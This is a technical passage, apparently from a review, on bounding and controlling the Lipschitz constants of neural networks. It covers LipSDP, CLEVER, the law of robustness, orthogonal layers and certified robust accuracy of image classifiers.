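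‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

The spectral norms are easy to approximate with the power method. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux showed how to do this with the software that computes gradients during training, without writing out the enormous matrix of a convolutional layer.

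The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the true Lipschitz constant by any factor. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, so its true constant is 0. Its first layer copies x into the pair (x, x), which stretches lengths by √2. Its second layer subtracts one member of the pair from the other and also has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. The second layer stretches differences most when the two members move in opposite directions, but the first layer always moves them together, and the product doesn't account for this.

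Szegedy's team published bounds of this kind for AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight layers of weights, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The bounds for the layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. None is large, but their product is about 790,000. Scaman and Virmaux later obtained a product of 36 million for AlexNet with different trained weights.

To test how close estimates come to the true Lipschitz constant, Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with 20 units in each hidden layer on a random smooth function of two inputs. Because the function had only two inputs, they could find the constant almost exactly by grid search.

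| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As depth increased from four to ten layers, the Lipschitz constant less than tripled, while the product grew almost six-hundredfold. For the deepest network, the product was more than a thousand times the constant.

The gap is far wider for large image classifiers, although nobody knows their true constants. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a calculated upper bound of 2,510 for one trained version of AlexNet and 9.67 trillion for GoogleNet, a deeper classifier. The largest magnifications found by sampling were 0.0073 for AlexNet and 0.048 for GoogleNet. The paper attributes the gap partly to the mismatch between layers and partly to ReLU and pooling layers, which tend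 to shrink differences. The sampled values are probably also too low, because a sample can easily miss the steepest direction.

### Tighter bounds from SeqLip and LipSDP

SeqLip, the method in the third column of the table, accounts for some of the mismatch between layers. Scaman and Virmaux split the network into pairs of consecutive layers and find the on-off pattern that gives each pair the largest combined stretch. They calculated that in an ideal case, where each layer stretches one direction far more than any other and these directions are random, the bound falls by a factor of about π for each layer of activations. For a network with five layers of weights, that is a factor of almost 100. The improvement in the table is smaller, a factor of 1.5 for four layers and 8 for ten.

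Large networks have too many patterns to check, so Scaman and Virmaux search for the worst one by gradient ascent and keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. This lowered the estimate for AlexNet to 5.45 million. They call the result an approximation of an upper bound. It cannot serve as a certificate, because the number is too small if the search misses the worst pattern.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a proven bound by analysing all the layers together. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows how it works. Let d be a change in x, and let v₁ and v₂ be the resulting changes in the two ReLU outputs. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so v₁ and v₂ both lie between 0 and d. The products v₁(d − v₁) and v₂(d − v₂) therefore cannot be negative. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

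d² − (v₁ − v₂)² = (d − v₁ − v₂)² + 2v₁(d − v₁) + 2v₂(d − v₂).

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output change v₁ − v₂ is never larger than d. The constant is therefore at most 1, which is half the product bound.

The two 2s on the right are multipliers, and LipSDP's main task is to find good ones. It assigns every hidden unit a multiplier of zero or more and requires that the rest of the expression, here the square (d − v₁ − v₂)², never be negative. Among the multipliers that meet this requirement, it searches for those that prove the smallest constant. Semidefinite programming, the branch of optimisation that solves such problems, gives the method its name.

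LipSDP does not reach the true value of 0 in this example because it uses only the range of each unit's slope. It therefore allows one ReLU to be on while the other is off, even though both always receive the same input. SeqLip also gives 1, for the same reason.

The computation LipSDP requires rises steeply with depth, because the matrix it has to check covers every hidden unit. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes two ways to reduce this computation. One uses a single multiplier for each layer, and the other splits the network into blocks and multiplies their bounds. Both make the bound looser. In the paper's tests on networks with 30 to 70 layers, LipSDP without this splitting did not finish within an hour.

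### Bounds for a small region

Near any one input, many units have a much narrower range of slopes than they do overall. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) used this to compute local bounds for networks as large as AlexNet and VGG-16, partly by tracking which units output zero. They reported bounds tighter than the global ones and the largest guaranteed radii known at the time for networks of that size.

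ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines local slopes with the multipliers of LipSDP. Xu and Sivaranjani replace the single large optimisation problem with a sequence of small ones, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of layers:

1. Choose an input and a radius ε, and run the network on that input to find the value entering each hidden unit.
2. For each unit in the first layer, bound how quickly its incoming value can change as the network's input changes. This bound is the length of the unit's weight vector.
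3. Multiply the bound by ε to find the range of values that can enter the unit, and find the smallest and largest slope of the activation function over that range.
4. Use these slopes to choose the layer's multipliers, and store the result in a matrix that carries the information forward.
5. Use the matrix to bound how quickly the values entering the next layer can change, then repeat steps 3 to 5 until the output layer, where the matrix gives the bound for the whole network.

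Suppose the value entering a tanh unit is 2 at the chosen input and changes at most 3 times as fast as the network's input. With ε = 0.1, the value stays between 1.7 and 2.3. The slope of tanh over that range is between 0.04 and 0.125, whereas a global method must use the full range from 0 to 1. A ReLU unit whose incoming value stays positive has a slope of 1, so it is linear throughout the region.

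The method has three versions, which differ in step 4. The most accurate gives each unit its own multiplier, a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest calculates the multipliers directly from a formula. All three give proven upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

Local bounds can be almost exact for small regions. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 units, for which the product bound was about 31 billion. The slope at the centre of the region was 0.0015, and no upper bound for the region can be smaller than that. As they shrank the region, the bounds from the two more accurate versions fell almost to this value. They note that local bounds for large regions come close to the global constant and may not justify the extra computation.

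They also compared two networks trained on MNIST. Both had three hidden layers of 128 units with the ELU activation, a variant of ReLU that curves below zero, and both classified at least 98 per cent of test images correctly. They trained one in the standard way and the other with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large slopes. For eight radii between 1/256 and 1/2, they computed local bounds around 20 randomly chosen images and attacked both networks on the test set with PGD, the iterative attack described earlier. At every radius, the regularised network had smaller bounds on average, and the attack succeeded against it less often.

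They then turned the local bounds for the regularised network into certified radii. The average radius was 6.14 times as large as with the product bound of 236.4. With that product bound, even a gap of 10 between the top two scores certifies a radius of only 0.03. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from using local information, since LipSDP would also have improved on the product bound without it. It covers only two networks and 20 images, so it is also weak evidence that smaller bounds go with greater robustness in general.

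These networks are small by current standards. The largest one Xu and Sivaranjani tested had 70 layers of 120 units, or about a million weights, while one layer of AlexNet has about 38 million. Xu and Sivaranjani list convolutional and residual networks, two common designs for image processing, as future work. One alternative is to design the network so that its constant is known in advance, for example by giving every layer a constant of 1.

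### Lower bounds from slopes and attacks

The magnification that an attack achieves is a lower bound on the constant, and researchers have used attacks this way to measure the sensitivity of super-resolution networks. The largest singular value of the Jacobian at an input is also a lower bound on the constant over any region that contains that input.

Finding the steepest point is harder. For smooth networks, Luo and colleagues suggest starting at some input and following the gradient of the slope uphill. This does not work for ReLU networks, because the slope is constant within each linear piece and its gradient there is zero. Scaman and Virmaux instead tried simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. For the ten-layer network in the table, it found a slope of only 5.8, about a third of the value from the grid search, even though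 the network had just two inputs. For a network with thousands of inputs, a lower bound may fall much further below the true constant.

### The CLEVER score and the dispute over it

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to correct for the steep points that sampling misses. Their score, called CLEVER, estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a classifier's decision:

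1. Pick random points within a distance R of the input, in many batches.
2. At each point, compute the length of the gradient of the predicted class's lead over a rival class.
3. Keep the largest length from each batch.
4. Fit a reversed Weibull distribution to these batch maxima. This is a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, and it has a highest possible value.
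5. Take that highest value as the local Lipschitz constant, and divide the lead at the input by it. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

The last step matches Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate, but uses an estimated constant instead of a proven bound. Using an estimate lets CLEVER work on large ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet and Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that its scores agreed with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

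Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He gave an example in which a staircase function rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters the network. The rounding is too fine to matter to the classifier, so an attacker can fool it about as easily as before. But a staircase function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then estimates a constant of 0 and gives the network the highest possible score.

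CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. Suppose the input is a single number and the ramps take up one billionth of each step. If CLEVER samples 200 batches of 1,024 points, it has a 99.98 per cent chance of missing every ramp. If it misses them all, it estimates a constant of 0 for a function whose true constant is a billion. The same failure can be produced for an image with many pixels by making the ramps narrower.

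This can happen even without an inserted staircase. Goodfellow points out that when a sigmoid unit is close to its limit, a computer may round its tiny slope to exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this occurs, so a user cannot tell whether a good score comes from a robust network or a failed estimate.

This problem, called gradient masking, was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it. According to the paper, designers can mask gradients without meaning to.

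Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses the raw scores before softmax, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and that its random samples are likely to escape small flat areas. They also stressed that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes an image. A designer who knows about a rounding step can keep it when running the network forward and ignore it when computing the gradient, because rounding barely changes the image.

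The test of this approach used 100 validation images and DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier. With the second-ranked class as the rival, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with each colour channel cut from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking steps no longer raised the score. For comparison, a strong attack needed an average perturbation of 0.206.

Weng and colleagues concluded that Goodfellow's concerns no longer applied. The experiment supports this conclusion for masking that the user knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that such cases might be fixable. It does not help with masking that nobody has noticed, and it does not make the estimate a guarantee. A score below the attack's perturbation size could still be too high, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

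The reply also introduced a second score, for networks with smooth activation functions, which takes curvature into account. Let γ be the lead at the input, b the length of its gradient there, and a the largest curvature of the lead within the search region. After a perturbation of length r, the lead is at least γ − br − ½ar², so the decision cannot change until r reaches

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a,

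provided r stays within the search region. With γ = 3, b = 1 and a = 2, this gives 1.30. The formula is a valid guarantee if a is known, but Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling, so a hidden steep region can mislead this score too. On a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10-style photographs, the original and new scores averaged 0.024 and 0.026 against the second-ranked class, while an attack needed 0.101.

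### Attention layers

The product bound requires every layer to have a finite constant. Brau and colleagues note an exception, attention layers, which are central to the transformer networks behind current language models and many image models. An attention layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of the whole list. In dot-product attention, a token's weights are the softmax of its dot products with all the tokens in the list. Real layers also multiply the tokens by learned matrices, but the problem appears even without them.

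Let the tokens be the three numbers 0, t and −t. The first token's product with each of the three is 0, so all the weights are one third and its new value is 0. Now raise the first token from 0 to a small number h. Its products with the other two become ht and −ht, so the weight on t rises and the weight on −t falls. To a close approximation, the new value is

h · (2t² + 1) / 3.

The slope is 67 if t is 10 and 6,667 if t is 100. It has no upper limit, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant when the tokens can take any value.

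The slope grows because attention multiplies inputs by one another. Softmax is not the cause, since Luo and colleagues show that its own constant is only ½. As with x², the constant is still finite on a bounded set. If all the tokens in the example lie between −B and B, the slope of the first token's new value with respect to that token never exceeds 2B² + 1. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a transformer that processes images has a finite constant if its other layers do. However, the bound depends heavily on that range, and in this example it rises from 3 at B = 1 to 201 at B = 10.

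## How small the constant can be while the network fits its data

A network that gives every input the same output has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it cannot fit training data whose targets differ. The smallest constant a network can have while fitting its data depends on how close together examples with different targets are and, according to a theorem from 2021, on how many parameters the network has.

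### The minimum set by pairs of examples

Suppose two inputs lie a distance s apart and their targets differ by t. A function that reproduces both targets changes its output by t over the distance s, so

L ≥ t/s.

If two images are 0.5 apart and have targets 1 and −1, L must be at least 4. For classifiers, *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) concludes that fitting two very close training examples of different classes requires a large constant near them. This assumes the scores have a fixed size. With targets of 0.1 and −0.1, the minimum falls to 0.4 and the decisions stay the same. The bound matters most where the size of the output has meaning, as with probabilities and restored images.

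If the function can take any form and has a single output, the pairs of examples are the only obstacle. Let the training inputs be x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ, and let L be the largest ratio t/s among all pairs. The function

f(x) = the smallest of the n values yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖

has constant L and reproduces every target. At the input xⱼ, the j-th value is exactly yⱼ, and the choice of L ensures that no other value is smaller. However, evaluating this function requires storing every training input in full. A model with fewer parameters may need a larger constant.

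### How far apart the classes of real images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four data sets. They used the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and compared the distances with the perturbation budgets commonly used in attacks.

| Data set | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Common attack budget |
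|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is at least three times the budget. The table leaves out a few duplicates and very noisy images, such as an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels. No function can fit both labels, because the distance between the copies is zero.

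Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are well separated. Their proof assumes that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. Moving the input by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so each score has Lipschitz constant 1/r. For an image of a cat, the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r keeps the cat score below 1 and every other score above 1, so the classification stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

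The proof requires the distance to every possible image of a class, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if closer pairs exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets. They were arguing against the view that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy. An earlier example supporting that view used artificial classes that overlap, unlike those in the four data sets.

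Trained networks fall far short of this ideal. Yang and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, attacking each network with PGD at a budget of 0.031. They also searched for the steepest change in the scores around each test image, which gives a lower bound on the local constant. The ordinary network classified 93.8 per cent of clean test images correctly but none under attack, and the average steepness they found was 426. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed by an attack, reduced the steepness to 26, with accuracies of 83.5 per cent on clean images and 43.5 per cent under attack. TRADES, a related method that penalises changes in the output near each training image, reduced it to 13, with accuracies of 84.5 and 48.6 per cent.

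The adversarially trained network did much better on its training images, classifying about 93 per cent of them correctly under attack. Much of the robustness it had learned around those images therefore did not carry over to new ones. On SVHN, adding dropout to one version of TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent and halved the steepness. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but slightly reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. These results support Yang and colleagues' claim that the distances between classes do not force a trade-off on these data sets, but they do not show how much data a network would need to learn the ideal classifier.

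### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with too few parameters must have a large constant if it fits noisy data too closely. They consider n training examples, each an input with d coordinates and a label between −1 and 1, and a model with p parameters. The theorem has four premises:

1. The labels are noisy, which means that the input does not fully determine the label. The noise level σ² is the average variance that remains in the label once the input is known. If a coin toss sets every label to 1 or −1, σ² is 1.
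2. The model fits the training data below the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε for some positive ε. Even the ideal predictor, which returns the average label for each input, has an error of about σ². A model can do better only by fitting the noise in these particular labels.
3. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a few distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value at nearly every input.
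4. The model depends smoothly on its parameters, so a small change in them changes every output only slightly. The parameters also have a limited size, no larger than some fixed power of n and d.

In the third premise, isoperimetry with constant c means that for every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L,

P(|f(x) − average| ≥ u) ≤ 2 · exp(−d · u² / (2cL²)).

Bubeck and Sellke scale the inputs so that their typical length is about 1. A normal distribution with variance 1/d in every coordinate satisfies the condition with c = 1. For d = 784 and L = 1, the chance that the output differs from its average by 0.2 or more is then less than one in three million.

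Under these premises, it is very likely that every model of the given kind that fits the data below the noise level has a constant of at least the order of

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose n is 60,000 and d is 784, as for MNIST. With 470,400 parameters, the square root is 10. Four times as many parameters bring it down to 5, and about 47 million, which is n times d, bring it down to 1. Solving n equations normally takes about n unknowns, so by this count a smooth fit needs d times as many parameters as a fit of any kind.

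### The counting argument

The proof compares how unlikely a smooth function is to fit random labels with how many functions the model can represent. The simplest case has labels of 1 and −1 chosen at random, and requires an exact fit:

1. Fix one function with constant L before seeing the data. Its average output is at least 1 away from one of the two labels.
2. By isoperimetry, the chance that the function outputs that label at a random input is at most 2 · exp(−d/(2cL²)).
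3. About half of the n examples carry that label, and the inputs are independent. The chance that the function fits all of them is therefore about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constant factors in the exponent.
4. If the model can represent N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L².
5. A model with p parameters represents infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid barely changes the outputs. With m grid values per parameter there are mᵖ functions, so log N is p · log m. Solving for L gives √(nd/p), apart from the logarithm.

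In one example, there are 100 data points, 50 with each label, and d = 1,000, c = 1 and L = 5. A fixed function outputs the unlikely label at a random input with probability at most 4 in a billion, and at all 50 inputs that have that label with probability at most about 10⁻⁴¹⁹. If each parameter has 1,000 grid values, p parameters give 10³ᵖ functions, so a fit becomes plausible only at about 140 parameters. If L is 10, about 31 are enough.

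The full proof assumes only an error below σ² − ε, rather than an exact fit. A function with such an error must correlate with the noise in the labels, and the same kind of counting argument shows how unlikely that correlation is.

### Why the bound is nearly tight, and what each premise does

Bubeck and Sellke also describe a model that nearly reaches the bound. It places a smooth bump at each training input, whose height equals that input's label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lie at least 1 apart, so the bumps do not overlap and the constant stays moderate however many there are. The model stores d coordinates and one label per example, or n(d + 1) numbers for n examples.

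A smaller model can first discard some of the coordinates. If it keeps 49 of 784, it needs about a sixteenth of the parameters, but the distances between inputs shrink by a factor of about 4, so the bumps must be four times as steep, as √(nd/p) predicts.

Without noise, the bound would fail, because if a smooth function gives the correct label at every input, even a very small model might contain it. The bound also does not apply if training stops as soon as the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which such early stopping helped robust training.

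The limit on the size of the parameters prevents a single parameter from storing unlimited information. To show that this limit is necessary, Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that can take extremely large values. Each whole-number value selects a different function from a very long list. For random labels, some function on the list fits at least three-quarters of the examples, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n. The activation function is too contrived for them to write down explicitly, but the example rules out a theorem that covers every network.

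### Objections and later versions of the law

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes that premise, but its bound is much weaker. According to *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026), Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded set, so the factor √d disappears. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters. For 60,000 examples with 784 coordinates, n^(1/d) is only 1.01.

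Peter keeps the original rate but relaxes its assumptions one at a time. In one version, the probability of a large deviation can fall more slowly than isoperimetry requires, provided the model is not too large for the number of examples. In another, the examples can form a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before. For mixtures, such as images from several classes, the result uses the average of the components' isoperimetry constants instead of the worst one.

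Another of Peter's extensions covers predictors with K outputs, for which the Euclidean bound is smaller by a factor of √K. This factor of √K disappears if the noise is independent of the input. The extension matters for image restoration because the target is a whole image. In super-resolution, many original images can give the same measurement, so the target varies even when the input is fixed, and this variation counts as noise under the law.

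The original conjecture, by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, concerned two-layer networks with weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke did not settle it because their proof requires bounded weights. Peter reports that Shmalo proved it in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU.

The proven constants are a further weakness. Peter states the basic bound with explicit numbers, which he did not try to optimise:

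L ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is at least p · log(48/ε). Take the case with 60,000 examples and 470,400 parameters, with random labels of 1 and −1, an exact fit and c = 1. The formula then guarantees only that L is at least about 0.01. The elementary bound is far stronger here, because two typical inputs are √2 apart, and opposite labels at that distance require a constant of at least 1.41. The law is therefore informative about how the minimum scales with n, d and p, but not about its value for a network of ordinary size.

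Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, and called the comparison highly speculative. They guessed that the images vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, which predicts that a robust network needs roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around three million. The prediction is closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but the wide range of possible dimensions makes it easy to satisfy. The experiments also measured robustness on new images under the maximum norm, while the law concerns the training error and the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

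### A large model can still have a large constant

The law gives a minimum for the constant but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues of two simplified networks. In one, called random features, training changes only the last layer, and the network stayed sensitive however many parameters it had. The other, which approximates the training of a very wide network, became robust once p reached the order of nd. Both have enough parameters to satisfy the law, so the difference comes from their design.

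Bubeck and Sellke also note that a function with a large constant can fit all the training data and still have an exponentially small average squared slope. The steep parts then occupy so little space that a random input almost never falls in one.

For classifiers, the distance to the decision boundary measures robustness more directly than the constant does. Peter describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues about classifiers from a finite collection that fit n samples exactly. The average distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the collection and is at least n. Quadrupling the capacity therefore allows up to four times the distance, whereas under the law of robustness the constant can fall only by half. Both results limit how robust a model of a given size can be, but neither guarantees that a larger model will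 be more robust.

### Building a layer with constant 1

Designers who want a small constant therefore build it into the network. The standard approach is to give every layer a constant of 1, so that the product over all the layers is also at most 1. A matrix W has a constant of 1 if it is orthogonal, which means its transpose Wᵀ is its inverse. The squared length of Wv is then vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv, so W preserves the length of every vector v.

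Ordinary training would destroy this property at the first update of the weights. One remedy is to train a different matrix θ without any restriction and compute W from it:

1. Form A = θ − θᵀ. Transposing A reverses its sign, so A is called skew-symmetric.
2. Compute the matrix exponential W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Use W as the layer's weight matrix. It is orthogonal because the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), and the product of the two is I.
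4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and update θ as usual.

For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. The layer only rotates its input, whatever value training gives to a.

The Cayley transform replaces the infinite series with a matrix inverse. In the form that Luo and colleagues give, it is

W = (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹.

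With a = 1, the result is also a rotation, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Luo and colleagues point out that the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. In two dimensions, this excludes the half-turn, which the transform only approaches as a grows without limit.

Convolutional layers need more work because their full matrices are enormous. Brau and colleagues explain that the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns, also splits a convolution into one small matrix per frequency. The designer can apply the Cayley transform to each small matrix and then transform back. A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths, so the whole layer has Lipschitz constant 1, but using the Fourier transform adds computation to every layer.

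BRO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds its small matrices as W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. This matrix flips the sign of the part of its input that is a combination of θ's columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If θ has the single column (1, 1), W turns (a, b) into (−b, −a), which has the same length.

LipNeXt, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), avoids learned convolutions and extends the approach to networks with billions of parameters. Each layer multiplies the values at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the results to neighbouring pixels, and then multiplies by Rᵀ. Shifting preserves length because it only rearranges numbers. The training algorithm updates R by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix, so R stays orthogonal.

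Implementation errors can still undermine the guarantee. Instead of using orthogonal matrices, some networks divide each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and overstates the certified radii. They report that Tobler and colleagues found such errors in the published code of GloRo, a certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that radius.

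### Why the loss must reward a large margin

A constant of 1 does not by itself produce useful certificates. A network could classify every image correctly by a margin of 0.001, which would give certified radii of only 0.0007. Because a network with constant 1 can have any decision boundary, training has to place the boundary far from the examples.

Certifying a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, in the Euclidean norm requires a margin of √2 · 0.141, or about 0.2. The simplest suitable loss is the hinge loss, which penalizes margins below 0.2 and is zero otherwise. Another common choice adapts cross-entropy by subtracting an offset m from the correct class's score, then dividing all scores by a temperature t before applying softmax.

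The two adjustments change which images influence training most. Suppose a two-class problem has a borderline image with a margin of 0.15 and a safe one with a margin of 1. Under plain cross-entropy, the loss falls at a rate of 0.46 per unit of margin for the borderline image and 0.27 for the safe one, so the safe image still has much of the influence even though its certificate is already large. With m = 0.2 and t = 0.05, and the loss multiplied by t to keep its scale, the rates are 0.73 and about one ten-millionth, which gives the borderline image almost all the influence.

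Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified robust accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on clean images, so a low temperature is not always best. The loss that Lai and colleagues designed for BRO also reduces the reward for images whose margins are already well above the target.

### Certified accuracy in practice

Chiron and colleagues compared LiST, their method for choosing the constant by calibration, with fixed constants and with adversarial training. They used versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, with all radii in the Euclidean norm.

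| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 0.3 | none |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.0 | 61.9 | none |
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

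The networks with ordinary or adversarial training have no certified accuracy because they lack a usable proven bound on their constants. The other two measures use different radii, so the difference between them does not show how loose the certificates are.

The effect of L in this table comes from the loss, since rescaling the scores after training would leave the certified radii unchanged. Chiron and colleagues point out that raising L is equivalent to lowering the temperature in the loss. At L = 1, widening the margins on images that are already safe still reduces the loss, and more than a third of the test images are misclassified. At L = 128, margins that are tiny relative to L are enough to reduce the loss, so accuracy is high but the certified radii are close to zero. Certified accuracy is highest at intermediate values of L.

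LiST without an offset settled at a constant of about 35. In a separate comparison, Chiron and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of only 25.8 per cent for LiST on CIFAR-10, with almost the same clean accuracy, so the 34.5 per cent in the table may depend on details of the training. At the same radius, LiST certified 10.4 per cent of CIFAR-100 test images and had a clean accuracy of 57.3 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs from ImageNet, the figures were 12.9 and 42.8 per cent.

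LiST's constant also rose with the number of training images, from 5.2 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to 34.7 for 50,000, a factor of 6.7. The law of robustness would give a factor of √50, or about 7.1, for a model of fixed size. The match may be a coincidence, because the law applies to models that fit the data below the noise level, and LiST sets its constant by calibration instead.

### Why adversarial training still leads

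Adversarially trained networks have no certificates, but they do better under the attacks that researchers have tried. In Chiron and colleagues' comparison, the network with L = 16 scored 85.5 per cent on clean images and the adversarially trained one scored 87.0. Under the same attack at radius 0.5, the L = 16 network scored almost 16 points lower than the adversarially trained one. Cautious certificates cannot explain a gap measured under identical attacks, so the constrained networks in this test were easier to fool.

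One likely reason is that adversarial training only has to flatten the scores near the data. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) notes that the local constant of such a classifier can be much smaller than its global one. A network built from layers with constant 1 is held to the same limit everywhere, including at inputs that never occur. Chiron and colleagues also trained their constrained networks on unperturbed images, so the training included no attacks.

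Measuring by certified accuracy widens the gap further, because certificates are conservative. The network with L = 128 had certificates at radius 0.141 for fewer than 1 per cent of test images, yet it classified 33 per cent correctly under attack at more than three times that radius. Some of that 33 per cent may still have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

Differences in training data make published records even harder to compare. Brau and colleagues describe an adversarially trained network with 74 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest they know of without a certificate. They give no norm or radius for this figure, so it is not comparable with the certified figures above. The network was trained on 300 million images generated by another model, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Generated images also help networks with a bounded constant, in some cases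 adding 8 percentage points to certified accuracy.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, conclude that it is hard to learn classifiers that remain robust on new images, and that the amount of training data is crucial. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. If that trend continued, an extra 30 points would take 64 times as much data. Yang and colleagues similarly found that adversarially trained networks were far more robust on their training images than on new ones. On these data sets, learning from limited data seems to be a greater obstacle to robustness than the distances between the classes.

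### Transformers with a bounded constant

Standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so designers who want one have to change how tokens influence each other. Brau and colleagues describe one option, which is to replace the dot product of two tokens with the negative of their squared distance.

The three tokens 0, t and −t from the previous section show the effect. With dot products, the slope of the first token's new value with respect to that token was (2t² + 1)/3, or 67 for t = 10. With squared distances and no learned matrices, it is

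(1 + 4t²e^(−t²)) / (1 + 2e^(−t²)).

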